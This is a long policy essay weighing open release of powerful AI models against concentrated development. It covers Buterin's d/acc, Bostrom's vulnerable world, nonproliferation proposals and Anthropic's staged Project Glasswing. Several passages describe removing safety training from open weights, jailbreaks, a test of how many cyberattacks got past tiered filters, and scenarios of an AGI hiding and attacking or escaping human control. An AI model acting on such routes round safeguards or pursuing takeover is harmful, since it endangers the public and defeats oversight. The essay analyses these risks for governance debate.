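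Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, argues that everyone who spoke against a ban had a business reason to do so. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and could use new customers as OpenAI and Anthropic try to depend on it less. Replit, which builds coding tools on other companies' models, would like those models to be cheaper. OpenAI may worry about officials deciding which models it can offer.

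Anthropic's refusal to sign also fits its interests, because it sells access to closed models, but Google and OpenAI do too, and they signed. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, sees little difference between the industry's rival camps and thinks their letters point towards the same future. Most of the companies that signed build on open models or sell to people who do. Their motives do not make their arguments wrong, but they do mean that the number of signatories adds little to the evidence.

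### Attackers keep their copies too

Nobody can take back downloaded weights, so a criminal can keep using them for attacks just as a clinic can keep using them for its software. Someone who runs the weights themselves can leave out the filters and logs of a hosted service, and has no account for a provider to suspend. The model will still have been trained to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can undo this. Vitalik Buterin, who favours open-source AI, describes the need for that extra training as only a "speed-bump".

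The June episode also illustrates this. Anthropic could respond to the Amazon report by adding a filter for every user of Fable 5 at once. If it had published the weights on 9 June, attackers would have run the model without the filter, even if careful users had installed it.

Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, replies that the off switch is part of a customer contract, not the model. It works only on a company's own customers, and he believes the people Anthropic fears were never among them. Several leading developers of open models are outside the US government's reach anyway, and Hugging Face already hosts two million open models.

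He is right that no American rule can recall the models already in circulation. But some attackers do use commercial services, which is why providers spend so much on filters and monitoring. Each release is also a separate decision, and the existing models are a poor reason to publish one that could do much more harm.

Hosted models are not secure either. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, which are ways of bypassing its safeguards. But the provider of a hosted model can fix its safeguards after release, whereas the publisher of open weights has to get them right beforehand and cannot be sure that it has.

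### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a company post on 27 July that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and, at least for some uses, strengthen competition. He also saw no point in stopping American businesses from using Chinese models, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

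His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and gain permanent military superiority. Whether it publishes the weights makes no difference to that danger, and the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for an army. He therefore asked for three measures:

- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
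- It should deter industrial-scale distillation, which he says lets Chinese developers come within a few months of the American frontier.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should pass mandatory safety tests before release.

Amodei disputed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and gave biology as a likely exception. He wanted testing to settle such questions, and thought China might cooperate because it too has reason to fear biological weapons.

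How far this differs from a ban depends on the tests. A model with a dangerous ability might pass if it is hosted, because its provider can filter requests and watch for misuse, but fail if its weights are open, because its publisher can do neither. A strict standard could therefore keep the most capable models closed without banning open weights. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies. Exempting weaker models, as Amodei suggests, would protect most small developers, but not one that wanted to publish a frontier model.

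### Defensive acceleration

In a 2023 essay quoted by Unchained, Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, endorsed a security-focused open-source movement over closed corporations. His case for openness does not depend on American leadership or on sales. He calls the wider programme defensive acceleration, or d/acc. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) explains it as speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack, without giving central authorities more power.

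He thinks the two aims depend on each other, because decentralised and democratic societies can survive where defence is easy. Where it is hard, he expects a period of general conflict and then rule by the strongest. He therefore criticises people who want decentralised AI but pay too little attention to defence. If attackers have the advantage, catastrophe will be a constant risk, and someone may offer protection and then stay in power for good. By this reasoning, publishing the weights of powerful models before the defences exist could cause the concentration of power that open models are meant to prevent.

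He also distrusts centralised control, because "the center is often itself the source of risk". He considers armed forces the most likely cause of a disaster with superintelligence, and expects governments to exempt them from safety rules. He would rather build protections that work whoever is in charge, such as secure software, indoor air filters, cheap virus detectors and published instructions for making vaccines.

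The objection he takes most seriously is that all this could take decades, while superintelligence may be only a few years away. His first answer is legal liability for harm, primarily for users but also for companies that offer or develop AI, and perhaps for the owners of poorly secured equipment that an AI takes over. His second is a worldwide pause button for emergencies. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. A pause could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two.

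This would restore an off switch, though a different kind from the one the Commerce Department used in June. The signatures would keep either every chip running or none, so nobody could cut off a single customer or country, and no government could exempt its own army. However, states would have to trust the bodies that sign, and the scheme deliberately excludes consumer computers. Buterin calls both measures stopgaps, because what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

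Openly published defences also avoid part of the problem with missile shields. If a laboratory publishes a vaccine recipe, rival powers receive it at the same time, so neither can attack while protected by a defence the other lacks. This works for protections that are easy to copy, but it does little for a country whose missiles would not survive a first strike.

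## The case for keeping the most capable AI with one or a few developers

Supporters of concentrated development expect the most capable AI to be dangerous enough that the number of people who control it matters a great deal. Unlike a published vaccine recipe, which helps almost everyone and arms almost nobody, a published AI able to design new pathogens would also arm anyone who wanted to use them. Some supporters would accept control by a handful of governments instead of a monopoly, and their arguments are often compatible with public use of a model whose weights stay with its developer.

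### The argument from numbers

Suppose that each holder of a dangerous AI has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, whether by accident or on purpose. If the holders are independent of each other, the probability that all N of them avoid one is (1 − p)^N. The probability of at least one catastrophe is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If five projects each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 9.6%. With a million holders at one in a million each, it is about 63%, even though each holder is 20,000 times less likely to cause a catastrophe than each project. These probabilities are only illustrations, because nobody has measured the actual risk for general AI.

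| Holders | Chance that each causes a catastrophe | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 2% | 9.6% |
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 63% |
| 1 million, with defences that stop 99% of the catastrophes | 1 in 100 million | 1% |

The simple formula ignores the ways holders are linked and the differences between them. If all five projects used the same flawed training method, they might all fail or all succeed, and the chance of at least one catastrophe would be closer to 2% than to 9.6%. Most people would never attempt mass murder, but a few would try as soon as they could, so who gets access matters more than how many do. A single reckless developer with a 15% chance of causing disaster is worse than five careful ones with a 2% chance each.

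The formula also leaves out defence. If wide access helped defenders to stop 99 out of every 100 catastrophes, the risk from a million holders would fall from 63% to 1%. The formula cannot settle whether wide access is dangerous, because access changes the chance that each holder causes a catastrophe (p) as well as the number of holders (N). It does show why supporters of concentration are not reassured by the fact that nearly all users are harmless.

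### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Nuclear weapons have not destroyed civilization, partly by luck. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard had instead discovered in 1933 that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In this scenario, secrecy would eventually have failed, and extortionists, nihilists and people who wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

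The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global problems when states' vital security interests are at stake.
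- People and states have widely varying motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. He argues that nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true.

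Bostrom calls the people in the last group the "apocalyptic residual" and finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He also warns that halving the size of this group might reduce the danger by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive a new weapon might be, even to within a factor of ten. Halving the number of people with access would probably help about as little. To make a large difference, concentration has to reduce the number of holders from millions to a few.

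Limiting a technology to a few holders does not prevent every catastrophe Bostrom describes. One is a "safe first strike", in which a technology lets whichever state attacks first destroy its enemy and survive. Two superpowers with ordinary motives could bring about that disaster. Reducing the number of holders from a million to two would keep the technology from terrorists but would not solve the problem of strategic stability. Bostrom proposes addressing that problem through global governance strong enough to bind even the great powers.

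Bostrom's remedies are the best objection to his argument. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to stop every would-be mass murderer. Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI would alert officers to suspicious behaviour. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Bostrom acknowledges that it could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government would be a single point of failure if a harmful ideology captured it. He leaves open whether the protection would be worth the danger.

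He also makes a milder proposal, under which a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order instead of anyone being able to buy a machine that makes it. This arrangement is much like a hosted AI service, which has many customers and few owners, so part of his argument counts against open weights but not against wide use.

### Equal access in the dangerous period

OpenAI's 2023 planning document called for the benefits of AGI, access to it and its governance to be widely and fairly shared. One reader who received a draft from Altman agreed about the benefits but not about early access. The reader expected that the first AGIs could give their owners a decisive strategic advantage over the rest of the world, and compared equal access to "a nuclear bomb in every household". The reader thought it critical that everyone have similar access once the most dangerous period had passed.

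The best reply to comparing AI with a bomb is that the same AI that finds a flaw in a hospital's software can also repair it, whereas a bomb can only destroy. The comparison also depends on early AGI being powerful enough for domination, which many experts doubt. Even if it is, someone must decide when the dangerous period is over, and a developer with exclusive control would have a strong reason to say that it isn't. A promise of later access is more credible if someone other than the developer can enforce it.

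OpenAI has since partly accepted the objection, and now supports wide access to the most powerful AI only if control comes first. The remaining disagreement is largely about when AI becomes too dangerous to share and who should decide.

### When one developer misjudges the danger

Disaster can happen even if everyone means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who all want what is best for everyone but disagree about what that is. Suppose that five developers have similar models and that publishing the weights of any one of them would do more harm than good, but each developer can only estimate the harms and benefits. If each acts on its own estimate, the most optimistic estimate determines whether the world is exposed to that harm.

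This is the unilateralist's curse, and the formula for independent holders also describes it. In the paper's main example, the true value of an action is −1 and each person's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%, and with five it is 58%.

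A real case comes from Australia, where many landowners could have introduced wild rabbits. In 1859 one of them, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two for hunting, and their descendants destroyed huge areas of farmland. A case closer to AI is the publication of the hydrogen bomb's design, which probably only four governments knew in the late 1970s. All four kept it secret, but the staff of an American magazine, *The Progressive*, worked it out and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

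"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" proposes that when several people could each take an action that affects everyone, each should be less willing to act alone. They can share evidence, defer to others or demand a larger expected benefit before acting. This remedy does not require a single developer, since five competitors could agree that none would publish a dangerous model without the others' consent. But companies also have commercial motives, which the paper's model leaves out, and competition may push them to publish sooner than an honest mistake about the risks would.

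*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay on LessWrong, replies that society already discourages people from acting alone, often too strongly. Its examples of people who were right to act alone include Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery. Bostrom and his co-authors admit it is "not at all clear" that their principle would have done more good than harm in the past.

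In the discussion of that essay, several readers answered that some new technologies have effects nobody can reverse. That is a good reason for special caution about open weights, since a developer can delay publishing them but cannot undo it. It is a weaker reason for caution about a hosted service. The curse also applies to vetoes, because under a rule of unanimous consent the most pessimistic developer could block a model that would do a lot of good.

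### More projects, more attempts

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively answer no, mainly because one project would concentrate power. A commenter replied by applying Bostrom's urn to AI development. Each new AGI is a draw that might be aligned or misaligned, so more projects mean more draws, even if nobody is racing. The commenter thought a single misaligned AGI could do more harm than an aligned one could prevent, because people are easy to kill and may give in to threats rather than die. The commenter therefore considered it safer to build one system, inspect it carefully, use it for alignment research, and build the next only when confident.

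Five developers could agree exactly on how dangerous their work is and still create five separate risks. This problem differs from the unilateralist's curse, which arises when developers disagree about the danger.

One reply is that more projects also mean more chances of success. A single responsible developer might find a reliable way to align AI and share it, or produce convincing evidence that the usual training methods are dangerous. The formula used to calculate the risk of catastrophe also applies to discoveries. If each of five projects had an independent 30% chance of finding a reliable method, there would be an 83% chance that at least one found it.

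Which effect matters more depends on whether one developer's success can protect the world from another's failure. The essay's author thought it could for the next few years, but that the balance might reverse once AI can design weapons able to end the world. The commenter doubted that companies would give valuable methods to competitors. Both could be right at different times. Several projects may be better while mistakes are survivable, and fewer may be better later. Governments would then need to notice when the change comes.

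#### Keeping the model safe from thieves

A thief who wants a dangerous model needs to break into only the least secure company that has one. One commenter imagined a thief with a 50% chance of stealing the model from a single central project. Even if dividing the effort among three companies cut the chance to 33% at each, the thief would have a 70% chance of getting at least one model. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate an advantage of having only one set of weights to guard.

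A single project would also be a more valuable target, and every hostile intelligence service would concentrate on it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang doubt that any AI company could keep its secrets from the most capable states without crippling itself. They write that Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. Excluding them would send talent abroad, and closing every route for spies could take years. A single project might well keep its model from criminals, but it would be much less likely to keep it from a rival great power.

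#### Being able to stop

Concentration could also make it easier to pause development. When five companies pause together, any one of them can end the pause by starting again. If each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to resume, there is a 41% chance that at least one will. A sole developer can spend the pause on safety without losing customers to a competitor.

The advantage of being able to pause safely disappears if the developer is alone only in its own country. A single American project would still have Chinese rivals and could safely pause only for as long as its lead lasted. Companies can also pause under competition, as OpenAI did in September 2026. A monopoly makes pausing easier, but it does not make the developer want to pause. The developer would have no competitor to expose its mistakes and might face less pressure to admit them.

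### Herd's argument that aligned AI could still be fatal

The most pessimistic case against wide access assumes that developers succeed in making AI obedient. Seth Herd expects them to succeed at least partly, but argues in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* that obedient AI could still lead to disaster if it spreads.

He first argues that people who run AI projects tend to like power and to prefer their own values to humanity's average, so they will want AI that obeys them. Obedience may also be easier to train than good values, because the owner can correct mistakes along the way. One reply is that an obedient superhuman AI should also be an excellent adviser and would warn its owner if an order was likely to end in catastrophe. Such warnings would help with foolish owners but not with malicious ones.

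Herd considers whether the first owners of AGI would carry out what he calls a "pivotal act", stopping anyone else from building it. If AI improves gradually, the first AGI will have no overwhelming new weapon. Its owners would have to hack rival projects and then monitor the world for new ones. This could fail or start a nuclear war, so they might well hesitate. If they did, AGI would spread.

Each of the new AGIs would soon be able to improve itself. Herd fears that someone will order one to hide, build self-replicating factories, grow more intelligent, and attack once it has an unstoppable weapon. He compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the others, whatever the others do, even though everyone would be better off if nobody did. The first attack may decide everything, leaving no second round in which to punish the attacker, so the advantage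 goes to whoever is most willing to be vicious.

A commenter argued that these steps contradict each other. If the first attacker wins, the first owner of AGI could win too, so a pivotal act cannot be so difficult. Herd replied that an attack can succeed and still be bloody and dangerous, so decent owners might put it off until the worst owner acted instead. This is a good answer, but it makes his argument depend on the owners' characters as well as on the technology.

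Other readers questioned how large the attacker's advantage would be. One thought that biotechnology came closest to giving attackers such a large advantage, and that most other fields did not. Another pointed out that an aggressor gives everyone else a reason to unite against it, so deterrence might grow stronger as more parties gained AGI. But an alliance can deter an attack only if its members would survive it and could identify the attacker.

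Deterrence also depends on how fast an AGI improves itself. An AGI that doubled its abilities every week in a hidden factory would be very hard to deter, while one that needed a year and several huge data centres would give others time to find it. The prisoner's dilemma may also be the wrong model, because most owners might choose peace if they were sure that others would too. In that case, inspections and weapons that can survive a first strike would reduce the temptation to attack.

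After discussing these objections, Herd changed some of his conclusions. He now expected the first groups with AGI to recognise the danger and attempt a pivotal act even if it was risky. He also thought the world could survive a handful of superintelligences controlled by a few governments, though not indefinitely unless the AIs found ways to cooperate that no human has thought of. He hoped the first holders would declare a worldwide moratorium on further AGI development, enforce it with as little force as possible and share the benefits widely. They would then use the time to build an AI with good values of its own, which could safely act without anyone's orders.

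The difficulty for strategic stability is getting from many potential holders to a few. A state that tried to stop all others from building AGI would give its rivals a reason to attack preventively, and a stable arrangement should remove that reason. Sharing the benefits would make Herd's moratorium more acceptable, but the other states would have to believe that the sharing would continue after they gave up their own programmes.

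### Nonproliferation

A less drastic way to limit the number of holders is to treat AI somewhat like nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes this to keep AI from terrorists and small hostile states. Its case rests on the claim that attackers have the advantage in biology, where cures lag behind new viruses, and against critical infrastructure. Power and water systems may run outdated software for decades because operators cannot easily interrupt them to install updates.

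The plan has three parts:

- **Chips.** Sellers would need licences that record where each advanced chip goes. Inspectors and tamper-evident cameras would check that it stayed there, and a chip that detected it had crossed the wrong border could disable itself.
- **Weights and research.** Developers would vet their staff and limit who can reach the weights. Governments would agree never to release the weights of a model as capable as an expert virologist.
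- **Services.** Providers would add identity checks to their filters, so that a verified virologist could get help that an anonymous customer could not.

The authors think that public release of such weights may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to use biological weapons. They also oppose a single government project that seeks a monopoly on superintelligence, because rivals could easily spot it by satellite and would not wait for it to succeed. They therefore want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists but let several great powers hold it, with the threat of sabotage restraining those powers.

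Aguirre (2025), in *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity*, gives another reason why equal access might help attackers more. The United States and its allies already have excellent physicists and virologists, while criminals and hostile states have far fewer. Giving everyone an AGI would therefore give more help to the side that lacks experts, much as if the United States had sent its scientists to teach in North Korea. He also notes that users removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 for about $200. But some defenders lack experts too. A great power may have enough security engineers, while a small clinic or a town's water company usually does not.

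Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, thinks nobody should build AGI until people can definitely keep it under control, and he does not want a trusted company to keep it for itself.

Critics doubt that nuclear controls are a good model for AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that those controls have taken decades of diplomacy, an international agency and even military confrontation. They were at least partly enforceable because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck for making a bomb. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) warns that the comparison sets expectations too high and distracts from practical rules for each sector.

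Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare AI chips to uranium because the computing power used to train a model largely determines its abilities. This is a strong argument about who can train the next frontier model, but a weaker one about models that already exist, because copying weights takes very little computing power. For this reason, the Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* concludes that nuclear-style controls are no longer sufficient once capable models run on users' own hardware.

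Controls on chips may also lose their effect as building AI becomes easier. Bergal's *AGI in a vulnerable world* describes how very many people might become able to build unsafe AGI before anyone can build a safe version. This is most likely if making AGI safe is much harder than making it capable, if progress depends more on ideas than on computing power, and if organisations cannot keep their ideas secret. In that case, even a developer that never published or sold its model would not be the only one with AGI for long.

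In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner instead proposes making the most of "adaptation buffers", the time between when a dangerous ability first appears in a frontier model and when it becomes cheap enough for almost anyone to obtain. Society can use that time to repair software, improve the detection of new diseases and prepare treatments. She considers this more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop such abilities from spreading.

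The two approaches overlap more than their titles suggest, because Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also describe nonproliferation as a way to gain time for better defences. They differ most on what to do when that time runs out. Governments can inspect a few hundred large data centres without watching ordinary citizens. If the same capability later fits on a laptop, stopping its spread would require surveillance much closer to the wearable tags in Bostrom's Panopticon.

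## Arrangements between the two: vetted access, one trainer with many sellers, and public scrutiny

Several proposals fall between giving everyone the strongest AI and leaving it with one or a few developers. One would give defenders a capability before everyone else. Others would separate the organisation that trains a model from the companies that sell it, spread ownership of the developer around the world, or open the developer's work to outside scientists.

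| Design | Who trains the model | Who uses it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Any developer | Approved defenders first, then wider groups | The developer, or a government that can give it orders |
| One trainer, many sellers | One closely watched project | Customers of competing companies | The project for new models, and each seller for its own customers |
| Open global investment | One or several companies with shareholders worldwide | Whoever the company and its host government allow | The company, its host government and perhaps other states acting together |
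| Public scrutiny | Existing developers | The developer's staff and thousands of outside researchers | The developer, under pressure from a better-informed public |

### Staged release and the adaptation buffer

Staged release is meant to make good use of Toner's adaptation buffer, the time before a dangerous new ability becomes widely available. The buffer exists because training the world's best model keeps getting more expensive, while matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. Toner writes that a task which needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later.

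She asks readers to imagine that nuclear bombs needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would start by watching a few enrichment plants and end up watching everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a given AI ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, can therefore delay its spread but not prevent it for long.

Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay open release by months or years, and they can forecast dangerous abilities earlier, for example by testing how much a model helps novices make a biological weapon. Many of the defences she lists, such as stockpiles of protective equipment and plans for recovering from a major cyberattack, hardly depend on AI.

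Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) state the aim more generally in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, defining adaptation as reducing the expected harm "from a given level of diffusion of a given AI capability". In the formula for independent holders, adaptation lowers p but doesn't change N. They recommend adaptation because controls on who develops and spreads AI become less feasible as the number of developers grows, and because those controls block good uses as well as bad ones.

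It is hard to know when a society has adapted enough to end the restrictions. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes measuring the capacities that help communities cope with shocks from AI, but a government would still have to decide what score is good enough.

The buffer could also be very short. Toner warns that someone might find a technique that suddenly makes already released models much better at hacking, and that several new threats might arrive within a few years. She is less confident that adaptation would work against AI that escapes human control, because people have long experience with dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

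### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried staged release in April 2026 with a scheme called Project Glasswing. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon. It kept the model off general sale and gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reported that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)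 predicted that many other developers would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. It also predicted that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the best tools, compared with the roughly 200 that had them.

A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to the partners, but the US government's order soon took both offline. When Fable 5's filters detected a request about hacking, biology, chemistry or copying the model, they passed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The public therefore got most of the model's abilities about nine weeks after the first partners did, but not its ability to attack software.

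With the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic released part of that ability too. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, anyone can use the model to search for flaws, but not to write programs that exploit them. This restriction still leaves defenders with the step they need, since only attackers and professional testers need to write exploits. However, an attacker who has found a flaw can write the exploit with another model or by hand.

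In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with a second scheme for security professionals and created three levels of access:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as analysing malicious software and checking whether a flaw is real.
- **Red Team Access** adds simulated attacks on systems that the user has permission to test.
- **Specialized Access** has the fewest restrictions and is for organisations that test systems such as power grids and flight controls.

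Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test of the access levels in which Claude Opus 5.5 attempted 50 multistage cyberattacks. Without special access, the filters stopped all 50 at the first request. With Defense Access, they stopped 46, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they stopped none, and 34 succeeded. A provider can therefore offer the same model at very different levels of danger, although the test does not show how easily a determined user could get around the filters.

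### Many flaws found, few repaired

Between April and July, Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had added about 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these were serious. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that the partners' figures came from only 33 organisations, and that developers had released just over 9,300 patches, or roughly one for every fourteen flaws.

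Repairs to open-source software have been much slower. By 2 November, Anthropic's public record of its open-source scans listed 37,966 findings, some of them unverified, and marked 217 as fixed, according to the security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). In the previous eight weeks, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. The record probably misses some repairs, since maintainers do not always announce them, but undercounting is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

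The delay comes after a flaw is discovered, when someone has to confirm it, report it, and write and test a repair, and users then have to install the update. Volunteers do much of this work for open-source projects, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service and rated six as minor.

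The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) also complained, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that Anthropic withheld details and asked people to trust it. Anthropic has good reason to withhold details of unrepaired flaws, but doing so also prevents outsiders from checking how well the scheme works. Schneier denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. If he is right, attackers already had similar tools and the partners' head start was smaller than Anthropic believed.

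VulnCheck found evidence that attackers had used only two of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The number might also be low because defenders repaired the flaws in time.

In October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It began offering open-source projects free scans and proposed repairs, and promised to provide engineers to operators of critical infrastructure. Early access seems to have helped most where an organisation could repair its own code, as Mozilla did. Elsewhere, a longer period of early access will achieve little unless someone also pays for the repairs.

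### One trainer, many sellers

A reader of Hadshar and Davidson's essay on a single Western AGI project proposed dividing the work. One project would do all the pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. It would also test the model for catastrophic risks and build the AI agents it needed for its own research, and the law would forbid it to do anything else.

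More than five companies would then adapt the model into products, test the safety of each use and sell access to the model. A hospital could choose between several medical assistants built on the same base model.

Having one trainer and many sellers is meant to combine the safety advantages of a single developer with the benefits of competition. Western companies would not race to train larger models, because only a single project could do so. That project could not charge monopoly prices to the public, favour its own products, or use its profits and its AI for political lobbying. But it might still race against China, and the proposal calls for more work on whether anyone could reliably limit its power.

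The limits might not hold. The project would keep its research agents, which are among the most powerful uses of general AI because they can help build the next model. Its staff would also have each model before any seller did. A ban on selling products would not stop them from using the AI in secret, so inspectors would have to monitor what the project ran on its own computers.

The boundary between training and adapting a model is also unclear. Much of a model's ability now comes from training after pre-training, so the sellers could start racing each other at that stage. Regulators would have to limit that training too, or accept that the sellers had become developers.

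If the sellers reached the model through the project's computers, the project could withdraw a dangerous model by cutting off their access, but it would also have the same power over them that a hosted provider has over its customers. If each seller had a copy of the weights, the project could not withdraw the model, and thieves would have at least six targets instead of one.

### Open global investment

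In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under government regulation, with shares on sale to people and governments around the world, including the host country's strategic rivals. He thinks existing property law may be more reliable than a new institution, and that influential investors would oppose any attempt to seize the company.

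In his example, an American company issues three classes of stock. All three pay out part of the profits, but a class A share carries one vote, a class B share ten and a class C share a thousand. Anyone could buy class A. The company might sell classes B and C only to citizens of countries that accept common rules for responsible AI, and reserve class C for founders and other key parties. A single country might be able to own up to 20% of the company.

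Bostrom offers these numbers only as an illustration, but they show how far profit and control can diverge. If 1% of the shares were class C and the rest were class A, the class C holders would cast 91% of the votes. A rival state that owned a fifth of the company through class A shares would receive a fifth of the profits but cast less than 2% of the votes.

Owning shares in the company would not give anyone the right to use its AI. The host government could ban exports of its best models, stop it from releasing a product or halt development. Bostrom accepts that rivals who fear this may keep building their own AGI even if they own shares. He expects shared ownership to reduce the urgency or scale of their efforts only "at the margins".

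He suggests ways to protect foreign owners. The host government could promise by treaty not to nationalise the company, and the company could place data centres abroad. Several countries could also hold keys to a remote off switch. Each would regularly send a signed message, and the American data centres would run only while enough messages arrived. Stopping them would take two-thirds of the key-holders, so no country could do it alone. This resembles Buterin's pause button, except that its purpose is to protect investors.

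The best defence of Bostrom's plan is his comparison of it with realistic alternatives. An AGI project owned by the US government would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. Even if all Americans had an equal stake, he calculates that the project would have a Gini coefficient of 0.96, on a scale of inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's ownership of shares. The difference is small, and shares with a thousand votes each could easily make control more unequal under share ownership than under the government project.

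The plan gives a rival a financial reason not to sabotage the leading developer. It does less to reassure a government that fears conquest, since dividends would not protect it from an American army with much better AI. Other governments might also freeze its shares in a crisis, as Western governments froze Russia's central bank reserves in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine.

Bostrom does not say whether one company would be better than several. If there were only one, the host government could block competitors or help the company buy them, which would give the company time to pause for safety. The plan would stay close to present conditions if there were several, and none would have as much power as a single company would.

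Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes giving the votes to governments instead. The United States would hold 52%, so it could settle ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or publish its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could block them but not make them by itself. Every founding member would have access to off switches in the project's data centres. The note concedes that the United States might not accept this, and suggests letting each founder destroy only its own share of the chips. Countries outside the project could buy access to some of its AI if they did not train large models of their own. Bostrom's plan does not guarantee owners such access.

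### Public knowledge and secured weights

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wants outsiders to know more about the AI that developers build. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he guesses that the public usually learns of a frontier ability three to nine months after it exists. He expects developers to hide AGI for longer while they use it to build stronger systems. A few dozen people would then have to judge whether those systems were safe, and a similarly small group of company leaders and officials would decide what to do about any warnings.

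Kokotajlo used to think openness would intensify the race. He now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that foreign spies will learn most of the secrets. The Manhattan Project hid the atomic bomb from nearly all of Congress but not from the Soviet Union. On this view, secrecy mainly keeps a country's own citizens and scientists from knowing what is happening.

He does not want developers to publish the weights, because terrorists could use them. He suggests that each developer should:

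- publish the scores of its best internal models once they reach an agreed level of ability;
- let at least 10,000 outside researchers test every model it uses internally, under close monitoring;
- publish a safety case, a written argument that its work is not endangering the public, and keep it up to date;
- let employees criticise the safety case in public without asking permission.

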